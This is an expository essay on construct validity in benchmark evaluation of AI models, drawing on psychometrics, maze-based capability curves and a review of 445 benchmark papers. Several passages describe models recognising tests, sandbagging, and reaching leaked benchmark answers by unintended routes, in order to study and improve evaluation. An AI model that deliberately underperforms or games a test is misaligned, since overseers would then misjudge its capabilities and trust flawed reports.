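# Construct validity and task demands in the evaluation of general-purpose AI models

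## What construct validity means for a test of an AI model

Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores support the claim that it measures the property its makers have in mind. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers want to measure things they can't observe directly, like intelligence or anxiety. AI researchers have taken it up because they face a similar problem. They test models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and use the scores to draw conclusions about what a model can do in general.

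Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) uses a case like this to compare two conclusions: that the system will also do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook, and that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. We can check the first by giving the system the textbook questions, but we can't check the second this way because reasoning is not a set of questions. It also includes common sense, adapting to new situations and keeping track of one's own thinking, and Olympiad problems test little of that. The system may well reason like an expert, but establishing this would take more evidence than a score of 75%.

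Researchers often skip this step. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a University of Oxford thesis, they report benchmark results "as if they are synonymous with general model capabilities". This habit also matters for regulation. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, so a benchmark that measures the wrong thing could put a model in the wrong legal class.

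### Constructs and the evidence for them

Mathematical reasoning is a construct, a property that people can't observe directly but infer from behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the paper that set out the idea, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To say that someone has the attribute is to predict how they will probably act in certain situations.

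The two psychologists had in mind cases where there is no accepted standard to check a test against. An employer who hires workers with a block-sorting test can compare the scores with later output, and need not care what the test measures. A psychologist who says that a test measures anxiety proneness has no such standard. In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) This is enough to predict sweating from the scores, but it doesn't establish that X measures anxiety proneness, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat at the thought of failing. The psychologist therefore looks at what else X correlates with, and finds correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness,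 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and close to 0 with social class and career aims. A theory of anxiety can account for this pattern better than ambition can.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that relate constructs to each other and to things people can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts, and they showed how to put rough bounds on that extent. For example, suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, a tentative lower bound for creativity's share is 36%. The true share would then be between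 36% and 84%. Most AI benchmarks are published without even rough bounds like these.

A known weakness of this approach is that when the observed correlations do not match the network, either the test or the theory may be wrong, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks that for language models, researchers should usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still new.

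### Two ways for a score to mislead, and a dispute about causes

By the 1990s psychologists were working with several separate kinds of validity. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) for a single concept of validity. In his view, validity is a property of the meaning people attach to a score, not of the test itself. The same test can therefore support a sound conclusion about one group of test-takers and an unsound one about another.

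Messick named two threats to validity, and both are common in AI evaluation. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow to cover important parts of the construct, as the Olympiad is if someone treats it as a test of reasoning in general. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also depend on something besides the construct, which can raise or lower them. Difficult prose in a history exam lowers the marks of pupils who know the history but read poorly, and a familiar passage in a reading test raises the marks of pupils who already know it. Similarly, if a language model's training data included the test questions, its score may reflect memory of the answers more than skill at the task.

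Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on how the evaluator defines the construct. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct of "mathematical power" that American teaching standards described. An evaluator who has not decided which of these constructs the test is meant to measure cannot say whether a badly worded but correct proof should lose marks.

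Messick also included the social consequences of using a test in his account of validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, proposed a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Correlations with other tests, however many, do not meet this standard. If larger models do better on a reasoning benchmark only because they have memorised more of the answers, its scores could still correlate well with those of every other reasoning benchmark, even though reasoning plays no part in producing them. Borsboom and his co-authors concluded that validation research should study the process by which an attribute affects the scores.

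Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, and he sees no robust mapping yet for anything as broad as reasoning. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, which requires only that constructs and measurements cohere.

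One can reasonably doubt that a model has the inner attribute a test is meant to measure. An evaluator can still find out what affects the model's scores by changing one feature of a test item, holding the rest fixed and checking whether success changes. This does not prove that the attribute exists, but it provides causal evidence that a table of correlations between benchmarks cannot.

### Four kinds of evidence

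Evaluators draw on much the same kinds of evidence, whatever they think about causes. Convergent validity means that scores on a test rise and fall with scores on tests of related constructs. For example, AI systems that do well on a test of critical thinking should also do well on tests of argumentation (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*). Discriminant validity means that scores correlate weakly, or not at all, with scores on tests of largely unrelated constructs, such as spatial reasoning in the case of critical thinking. Predictive validity means that scores predict later outcomes. If a test of emotional understanding has predictive validity, the chatbots that score highest should later get better reviews from users.

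External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to other test-takers or other settings. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test that works well on people. The dog scores nothing, mainly because it cannot read, so the result is almost no evidence of how intelligent it is. Using a test on the wrong kind of test-taker can also overstate ability. Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that involve completing a grid of symbols, are a good indicator of fluid intelligence in humans. In the 1990s, computer programs were beating most people at them, after programmers had encoded the features of the puzzles by hand, but such a program might be able to do nothing else. External validity also includes whether success in the test carries over to real use, which is usually what a company deploying a model wants to know.

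Convergent and discriminant evidence is harder to interpret for models than for people, for two reasons. First, model size can confound it. The Oxford thesis found that when researchers apply the usual statistical models of social science to benchmark results, the "capabilities" they extract are often proxies for model size. Two benchmarks may therefore correlate simply because bigger models do better on both, in which case a discriminant check will fail even if the constructs are distinct. Second, the expected relations between constructs come from human psychology. In people, reasoning correlates with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Freiesleben cites studies which suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. That might count against the reasoning benchmarks, or it might equally mean that the two abilities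 are not linked in models as they are in people.

### Performance and capability

Burden, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, uses mazes to fix some terms that the rest of the subject relies on. A task is a family of problems, such as finding a path through a maze. A task instance is one concrete item, here a single maze with its own width, height, walls and goal. Performance is how well a system scores on a given set of instances. The usual benchmark score is an average:

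Ψ = Σ p(μ) · ψ(μ)

Here ψ(μ) is the system's expected result on instance μ, for example its chance of solving that maze, and p(μ) is the weight of that instance in the test. The weights are a problem because they describe only the test, yet the score depends on them as much as on what the system does.

A capability is an inferred property of the system that explains its performance and should not change with the mix of test items. Burden suggests that for mazes, one such property could be the size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve. To see how capability differs from performance, suppose an agent takes a test of 100 square mazes, and the evaluators then decide that the test is too easy and add 100 harder ones.

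| Side of maze, in cells | Solved in the first test | Solved in the enlarged test | Success rate at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| 10 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| 15 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| 20 | 6 of 20 | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| 25 | none set | 3 of 60 | 5% |
| All mazes | 83 of 100 | 98 of 200 | |

The agent's score falls from 83% to 49% between the two tests, although the agent hasn't changed. In both tests, the largest maze it solves reliably, meaning at least four times in five, has a side of 15. That figure is also more useful than either percentage to someone with a new maze of side 12, because they can use it to predict that the agent will probably solve the maze.

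Percentages can still rank systems that take the same test, and a ranking is enough for many purposes. But a high score may only mean that the mazes were small. Two systems that both score 99% may differ widely on mazes the test did not include.

The size figure is stable only under three conditions, which an evaluator has to check. First, the test must contain mazes on both sides of the agent's limit, since a set with no mazes above side 15 could not locate it. Second, size must be what makes the mazes hard. If the added mazes had more dead ends as well as longer sides, the success rate at side 15 might have dropped too, and a single number for size would no longer describe the agent. Third, the agent must mostly succeed on mazes below its limit and fail on those above it. A single level of capability would poorly summarize a chess program that beats a world champion and then loses to an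 amateur, an example Burden raises.

### From a cut-off to a curve

The agent in the table does not solve every maze up to some size and then none. Its success rate declines gradually, and a logistic curve is a common way to describe such a decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − demand))

The demand of a task instance is how much of the capability it requires. Demand and capability are on the same scale, and the formula uses only the difference between them. When the demand exceeds the capability by 2, the chance of success is about 12%. When they are equal it is 50%, and when the capability exceeds the demand by 2 it is about 88%. Each one-unit increase in capability relative to demand multiplies the odds of success by e, or roughly 2.7.

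Applying this to the mazes requires choosing a unit. If one unit is two cells of side length and the agent's capability is set at a side of 18 cells, the curve gives success rates of about 98% at side 10, 82% at side 15, 27% at side 20 and 3% at side 25, which is close to the table. The capability figure also depends on which success rate is chosen, by convention, to define it. The agent's level is 18 at a 50% success rate and about 15 at 80%. Either threshold works as long as evaluators use the same one for every system.

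Psychologists have used curves of this shape for decades in item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer. The simplest version uses the formula above, with difficulty in place of demand. Unlike demand, difficulty is estimated from the test-takers' own results, so an item counts as harder when more of them fail it.

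This is already a large improvement on adding up correct answers, which gives easy and hard questions the same weight. Wang and colleagues also value the method because it puts ability and difficulty on one scale, so evaluators can compare systems that answered different questions. Evaluators need to make such comparisons if they keep replacing test items that may have leaked into training data.

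Estimating an item's difficulty requires a population of test-takers, and Burden doubts that AI models form a suitable one. These estimates work well with a large and fairly stable group of people. There are far fewer leading models, and new ones keep replacing them, so an item's difficulty may shift too often to be useful. Wang and colleagues say that item response theory can predict a model's success on items it has not seen, but this requires knowing each item's difficulty, which ordinarily means having other test-takers try the item first. The resulting estimate also doesn't explain why the item is hard.

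Burden proposes taking the difficulty from the item itself. He suggests framing specific capabilities in terms of the demands of task instances, "expressed as physical or measurable properties", such as the length of a maze's side. An evaluator can measure this length before any system has attempted the maze, and it stays the same when better systems arrive. Evaluators would then model how demands and capabilities together produce success or failure, infer the capabilities from the results, and use them to predict performance on untried instances.

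Burden described this work in 2024 as very young and acknowledged that choosing the properties is difficult. What is hard for a system depends on its strategy, and machine learning often produces strategies that nobody anticipated. For example, an agent that follows the left-hand wall may solve a very large maze but get stuck in a small one whose walls form a loop around the goal.

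## Why construct validity is hard to secure for general-purpose models

Listing what makes a task hard is difficult even for a narrow task like solving a maze. A general-purpose model attempts almost any task users can describe, and users can combine tasks freely, for example by asking for an equation's solution as a Latin poem. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about such a model from a test of ordinary size faces several separate problems, and solving one usually does not solve the others.

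### Too many kinds of task to test

Suppose that an evaluator knows which features make a task hard and divides each feature into ten levels. One feature gives ten kinds of task instance, and every further feature multiplies the number by ten. A test of 1,000 items can then cover the following share of the combinations at best:

| Features | Combinations of levels | Largest share with at least one item |
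|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.00001% |

Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Burden points out that it prevents developers from training a model on every combination and evaluators from testing it on every one.

Nobody can draw a random sample of the tasks a general-purpose model will be used for, because users keep finding new uses for it. With such a sample of 1,000 tasks, an evaluator could estimate the model's average success rate with a margin of error of about three percentage points, however many features the tasks have. But the average would not show whether the model will succeed at a particular user's task.

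In practice, evaluators often test a capability on only a narrow range of the tasks that call for it. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks run on more than 30 models, originally tested sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable) with a single set of film reviews. Burden imagines a system with no grasp of sentiment that might still do quite well by finding the film's title in the review, looking up the film's average rating and answering "positive" if the rating is high. To guard against this, HELM added reviews with small changes that reverse the verdict, but such reviews take a long time to write, and these still cover only films.

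*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Calculators aren't allowed, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark made of AIME questions therefore leaves out problems with awkward numbers, no matter how many years of exams it includes.

### Tests that depend on how people and animals work

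Tests for people can be short because human abilities tend to correlate. Psychologists care about the grid puzzles in Raven's Progressive Matrices because people who solve them well also tend to handle other kinds of unfamiliar problems well. As Burden explains, this correlation probably depends on the cognitive architecture and evolutionary history that people share. Some programs have beaten most people at the puzzles, but they had neither, so their scores were not evidence of fluid intelligence.

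In 2023, journalists reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed a bar exam, and Burden thinks such reports lead readers to expect a lawyer's general competence. The exam samples only part of a lawyer's work. It can leave out the rest because human candidates who pass have usually learned much else, including that the court decisions they cite must be real. That same year, a court fined a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to look for precedents and had cited decisions that the chatbot had made up.

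Tests for animals can depend on instincts. *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (Chiandetti and Vallortigara, 2011) studied object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Newly hatched chicks imprint on an object, becoming attached to it and following it around. The researchers let chicks imprint on an object (Burden mentions a plastic cylinder), made it disappear and then showed them two screens that differed in slant, height or width. The chicks consistently chose the screen that could have been hiding the object, even when the researchers had prevented them from touching or pecking at it beforehand.

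The experiment works because a chick wants to get back to the object. An AI agent has no such urge, so if it wandered to either screen at random, this would not show that it lacked object permanence. Wanting the object is an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires that is not part of the capability it is meant to measure. Chicks meet this demand without training. An evaluator could train an agent to seek the object, but the agent might instead learn to head for the larger screen.

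Psychologists have a formal check for whether a test carries over from one group to another. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should apply it before they interpret a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait. Write X for the answers, ξ for the level of the trait and g for the group. The test has measurement invariance if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

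Measurement invariance means that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If it fails between people and models, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if they have it at all. Similar average scores don't show that invariance holds. On personality questionnaires with a five-point scale, people's averages are often near the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every question also averages near the middle, because the scoring reverses about half of the items.

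Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used those reversed items to find out what the questionnaires measure in models. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. If θ is the trait, b is the tendency to agree and m is the middle of the scale, then the average answer is θ + b on ordinary items and 2m − θ + b on reversed ones. Provided that trait and tendency vary independently, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is

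σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

The correlation is therefore negative when respondents differ mostly in the trait, and positive when they differ mostly in how readily they agree. It ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits among 20,993 people, and from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 language models. The researchers estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people.

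This study concerns personality, and 46 of its models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models had less bias, and on two traits they roughly matched the median person, so the result may overstate the problem for the strongest models. It is still a clear case of an instrument that works on thousands of people but measures mostly something else in models. Checking whether the models answered consistently would not have revealed this. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and found moderately reliable scores. But according to Sühr and colleagues, ranking the models by these scores did not give the same order as ranking them by their behaviour in practical tasks.

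### No stable population to compare with

Many tests for people are norm-referenced, meaning a score gives the test-taker's position in a group. An IQ of 115, for example, is one standard deviation above the reference group's average. Such a scale is useful only if the group is large and changes slowly, which is not true of leading AI models. A model that outscores 90% of leading models in January may outscore only half of those leading in December, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

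It is also unclear what should count as a member of the group. Burden asks whether training the same architecture twice on the same data would produce similar systems, and where a fine-tuned model (one trained further for some purpose) belongs. Researchers can rarely check the first question because training a leading model costs so much. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list what an evaluator must record just to identify the system tested, including the model's version, settings, available tools, and token or query budget. The same model with and without a search tool might reasonably count as two test-takers.

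Having more models does not necessarily help. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists more than 4,500 models, but many are variants of the same few base models, so the number of independent test-takers is far smaller. This complicates population-based methods, which estimate capabilities from the scores of many models together, because their scales can shift as the set of models changes.

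Burden recommends criterion-referenced tests, which compare each system with a fixed standard, as a driving test does. He concedes that these require a much better understanding of the property being measured. To set a fixed standard for reasoning, for example, someone has to work out what a competent reasoner should be able to do, whereas comparing a system with other test-takers only requires that they all take the same test.

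### Questions the model has seen before

A language model may have memorized test answers, because much of its training data comes from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. Freiesleben treats this as violating a basic statistical condition, that a test set should be independent of the test-takers. Psychologists protect this condition by keeping test items away from the people they test, which is much harder with a model trained on a large part of the internet.

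A model can also benefit without having seen the exact questions. According to Bean and colleagues, it may have memorised part of an answer or some closely related text. When developers use the same benchmark for years, they keep the techniques that raise its score, so their methods gradually become fitted to the test. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions than on similar ones from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination.

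Models that can browse the web may also find leaked answers during a test. Anthropic reported such a case in a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its test results. The case involved BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. An improved check of the best single-agent run flagged three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The check also flagged 11 answers in a run with several agents. When Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those questions again, the agents still answered eight correctly. The effect was small here, but readers could not have known that from the final score alone.

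### Models that recognise a test

People sometimes behave differently because they believe someone is watching them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. A model might do the same if it recognises a test. It could behave better than usual, deliberately underperform (sandbagging), or exploit the fact that the task is a test.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. The questions that worked best varied by model, so the researchers chose the best set for each one. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so 0.5 is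 guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model scored highest.

The researchers asked the models outright, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to the rate at which models become suspicious unprompted. Some of the apparent skill also comes from writing style. In a side experiment with real-use records, models from every family rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues correct for this effect where they can.

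The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how far models' own values tilt their answers, found that adding a note to each prompt stating that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of the models tested. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. The two findings are compatible, since an explicit note is a stronger signal than a suspicion. The second paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

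### Answers that examiners cannot check

Most tests need an answer key written by someone who knows the answers. In some fields, scoring is easy even when the system is far better than any person. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a video game produces its own score. Burden contrasts these games with detecting breast cancer in mammograms, where building a test takes medical expertise. If the system detects something that the experts missed, it will be scored as an error.

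When scores on ordinary benchmarks get high, a higher score may not indicate a better model. Sühr and colleagues list errors in questions and labels among known benchmark flaws. Suppose the answer key to a multiple-choice test is wrong on 5% of the questions. A model that answers everything correctly will score 95%, while a worse model that has memorised the key can score 100%.

Researchers have looked for ways to evaluate systems without an answer key. One is to check a model's answers for contradictions, since contradictory answers cannot both be right, but this misses errors that are consistent with each other. Another is "sandwiching", in which people evaluate a model that is better than they are at a task but worse than specialists, who can then check whether the evaluators were misled. This works only while some specialists are better than the model. Burden concluded in 2024 that no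 existing approach was fully satisfactory for systems that outperform all of humanity at a task.

### Common practice in 445 benchmark papers

Benchmark makers could do a good deal about some of these problems, and Bean and colleagues studied how much they do. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these for relevance, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

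Most of the papers (78.2%) define the phenomenon they want to measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested. Convenience sampling, or using whatever data is easy to get, supplies all the items in 12.3% of the papers and some of the items in another 27.0%. Fewer than one benchmark in ten uses complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, although a lead of 78% to 74% on a 200-question test could easily be due to chance. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offer any evidence that their benchmark is valid.

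These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers separately, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at these conferences, and anything after 2024. But nearly every paper had at least one weakness, so moderate disagreement between reviewers wouldn't change the overall finding.

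Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for example by testing separately whether models can follow the required answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination by checking for it and keeping some items secret.
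6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse errors to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the phenomenon.

The eight recommendations are sound, and most cost little compared with training a model. They deal directly with coverage and contamination. None addresses models that detect when they are being tested, and they offer little help when a model outperforms the people who wrote the answer key.

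### How much evidence a claim needs

A benchmark with several of these weaknesses may still support a modest claim. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore assess the claim and its evidence together, and ask for more evidence the further the claim goes beyond what the benchmark measures. They illustrate this with GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a web search.

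Suppose a developer claims only that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. GPQA measures this directly, so the developer needs to show that the questions cover the subjects well and that the result holds outside the test. Experts wrote the questions, which helps with coverage, though the choice of experts may have left out some subfields. Comparisons with other science tests would help show that the result holds more widely.

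If the developer claims that the model can answer scientific questions in general, the evidence also has to show that GPQA scores predict success on other questions. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with results on real graduate exams. To claim that the model can reason in general, the developer would also have to show that GPQA scores agree with scores on other reasoning tests and don't merely reflect specialised knowledge or memory. Salaudeen and colleagues find no such comparison in the original GPQA paper, the only source of evidence they consider in this case.

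According to Freiesleben, a serious case for a claim about reasoning would begin with a theory of how reasoning relates to other capabilities. He suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has a general factor at the top, broad capabilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into scores for the broad capabilities, and check whether these scores correlate across models as the theory predicts. It is far easier to give a model hundreds of tasks than to find people willing to do them all.

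Freiesleben would start with a theory of human minds even though it may not fit models, because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense. Sühr and colleagues would rather define constructs specifically for AI, though some may overlap with human ones. Freiesleben's choice keeps terms consistent with how readers understand them, but his final check uses correlations across models, which raises the problem of finding a suitable population again.

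Some evaluators would avoid these difficulties by making no claim about constructs. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that the evidence a test needs depends on its use. If Olympiad scores reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, a school can use them to make that prediction without knowing whether they measure reasoning or pattern recognition. Similarly, a company that wants a model to sort invoices can test it on a random sample of its own invoices. Construct validity is then trivially satisfied because the company has directly measured what it wants to know.

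This view is right for a fixed task, and many users of AI need nothing more. But if the task changes, for example because the company starts to receive handwritten invoices, the old result may no longer apply. The company cannot predict how the model will do on the new invoices without knowing what made the old ones easy or hard. Narrow claims are also subject to the other problems. For example, a high score on GPQA is poor evidence that a model will succeed on new questions of the same kind if it has memorised the old ones.

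### Where better-described items would help

Describing each item by its demands would help most with coverage. Six demands at ten levels each make a million combinations, but if the chance of success falls along a regular curve as each demand rises, an evaluator can estimate six capability levels and use them to predict results for the combinations the test left out. However, a model might handle long texts and double negatives well separately and still fail when a long text contains double negatives, so the test has to include enough combinations to detect such cases.

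Evaluators who can measure demands from the item itself also don't need a population of models. They can replace leaked items more easily, by writing new ones with the same demands. If a model does much better on the old items than on new ones at the same demand levels, it has probably seen the old ones. Bean and colleagues suggest grading how much reading comprehension and logical reasoning each GSM8K problem requires, and other researchers have since audited whole benchmarks by their demands.

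Better descriptions partly solve the problem with tests borrowed from people. They can show that a test of object permanence also requires a desire to find the object, but they don't establish that success would mean the same thing in a model as in a chick. Whether evaluators can test models that surpass them depends largely on the demand. They can test an agent on mazes far beyond human ability because they can generate a maze of any size together with a correct path through it. They can't do the same for a demand whose levels depend on expert judgement once the tasks are too hard for the experts.

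Item descriptions cannot solve the problem of models recognising tests. If a model deliberately fails the harder items, its results may look the same as those of a weaker model, and an evaluator who trusts them will underestimate its capability. Items that vary one feature at a time may even be easier to recognise as a test than ordinary requests. To find out whether a model is deliberately underperforming, evaluators need evidence from outside the test, such as records of real use or access to the model's internal workings.

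## Which measurable properties of a task can serve as demands

Like the side length of a maze, the number of objects in a memory test is a property of a task instance that evaluators can use as a demand. Remembering a certain number of objects takes a memory capability at least as high as that number (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*). Most properties of a task are not demands, and some that seem like good demands work for people but not for AI models.

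### How a demand gives a capability its unit

Demand and capability share a scale, so the unit an evaluator chooses for the demand is also the unit of the capability. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to walk to a visible goal and varies only the distance, in metres. If the agent's success falls along a logistic curve, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − d)))

Here d is the distance in metres, C is the agent's navigation capability, defined as the distance at which it reaches the goal half the time, and k sets how sharply success falls with each extra metre. With C = 20 and k = 0.25, the agent reaches the goal 88% of the time at 12 metres, 50% at 20 metres and 12% at 28 metres.

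The midpoint is 50% only if the curve runs from 100% down to zero. An agent that has to pick one of four doors can succeed a quarter of the time by guessing, so its curve levels off at 25% and has its midpoint at 62.5%.

Ordinary item response theory provides no such unit. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 1.7 means nothing by itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the term "capability anchoring" for tying such a scale to something outside the test, like metres or minutes.

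Measuring capability in metres makes it easier to interpret, but doesn't guarantee that equal steps are equally hard. Improving from 10 to 20 metres may be much easier than improving from 20 to 30. The midpoint, however, marks the same physical distance whether the evaluator works in metres, feet or the logarithm of metres. It is therefore safer to say that an agent's capability is 20 metres than to say that the agent is twice as capable as one at 10 metres.

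### Four requirements

Burden describes a task instance as the output of a set of parameters, written μ = M(x₁, ..., xₙ). Together the parameters determine the instance completely, but only some of them can serve as demands. A demand should meet four requirements:

1. Evaluators can find its value for an instance before they test any model on that instance.
2. Its value doesn't depend on models' scores, so it stays the same when better models arrive.
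3. Evaluators can give a reason why more of it should require more of the capability.
4. Success becomes less likely as it rises, if everything else stays the same.

The first two are easy to confuse. For example, a benchmark maker could label each question with the share of last year's models that failed it. These labels would exist before this year's models took the test, but they would still come from models' scores, and a different set of models would have produced different labels.

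Requiring a reason why a property makes a task harder rules out properties that merely correlate with difficulty. In many exams, for example, examiners put the hardest questions last. The question number is known in advance, does not depend on any model's score and predicts failure quite well, but it is not a demand because it does not make the question harder. If the examiner shuffled the questions, their numbers would no longer predict failure.

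A property can also affect success even when neither end of its scale is harder. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents look for a reward in a simulated 3D arena, the reward could be to the agent's left or right. The side affects how well an agent that prefers turning left performs, but neither side requires better navigation. Burden and colleagues therefore treat position as interacting with an agent's bias. They treat the reward's size as a demand because smaller rewards are harder to see, and they reverse the scale so that higher values mean greater demand.

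Evaluators need test results to check the last requirement, so any property is provisional until they have tested some models. Nguyen and Fithian would also check whether the property means the same thing across tasks, and whether a given increase in it makes a task harder by the same amount everywhere on the scale.

### Earlier versions of the idea in psychology

Psychologists were explaining difficulty by the features of test items long before AI evaluators took it up. Fischer (1973), in *The linear logistic test model as an instrument in educational research*, studied calculus exercises and broke each one down into the operations it required, such as applying the rule for differentiating a product. The model keeps the logistic curve of item response theory but replaces each item's separate difficulty with a weighted sum:

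difficulty of item i = w₁f₁ᵢ + w₂f₂ᵢ + ... + c

Each f says how much of a feature the item has, each w says how much that feature adds to difficulty, and c is a constant. Suppose that for addition problems every digit in the longer number adds 0.3, every carry adds 0.8 and the constant is −2. A pupil with an ability of 0.2 would then do as follows:

| Problem | Digits | Carries | Difficulty | Chance of success |
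|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 + 36 | 2 | 0 | −1.4 | 83% |
| 58 + 67 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 4,857 + 2,968 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 20% |

The formula also applies to problems that nobody has tried. The sum 999 + 999 has three digits and three carries, so its difficulty is 1.3 and the pupil has about a 25% chance of solving it.

Fischer's method still depends on a population because it estimates the weights from test-takers' answers. Anyone can count the carries in a sum, but the weight of 0.8 per carry describes the pupils who supplied the data. For an AI model that runs a calculator program, the weight might be close to zero. The formula also assumes that the listed features explain all of the difficulty, which they rarely do. Nguyen and Fithian use a later version of Fischer's model that lets a task be harder or easier than its features predict.

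*Construct validity* (Embretson, 1983) explains what such features contribute to validity by distinguishing construct representation from nomothetic span. Construct representation refers to the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer an item. Nomothetic span is the pattern of correlations between the test and other measures. Cronbach and Meehl's evidence about anxiety was mostly correlational. To study construct representation, researchers instead change the features of items and observe how the answers change. This method relies on differences between items and doesn't require test-takers who differ from each other, so it can be used to evaluate a single model.

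The Lexile Framework, which schools use to match children with books, went further and gave ability a public unit. Nguyen and Fithian name it as a forerunner of today's attempts to anchor AI capabilities. Stenner and colleagues, who developed it in the 1980s, calculate the difficulty of a text from two properties:

difficulty = 9.82 × log(mean sentence length) − 2.15 × (mean log word frequency) − constant

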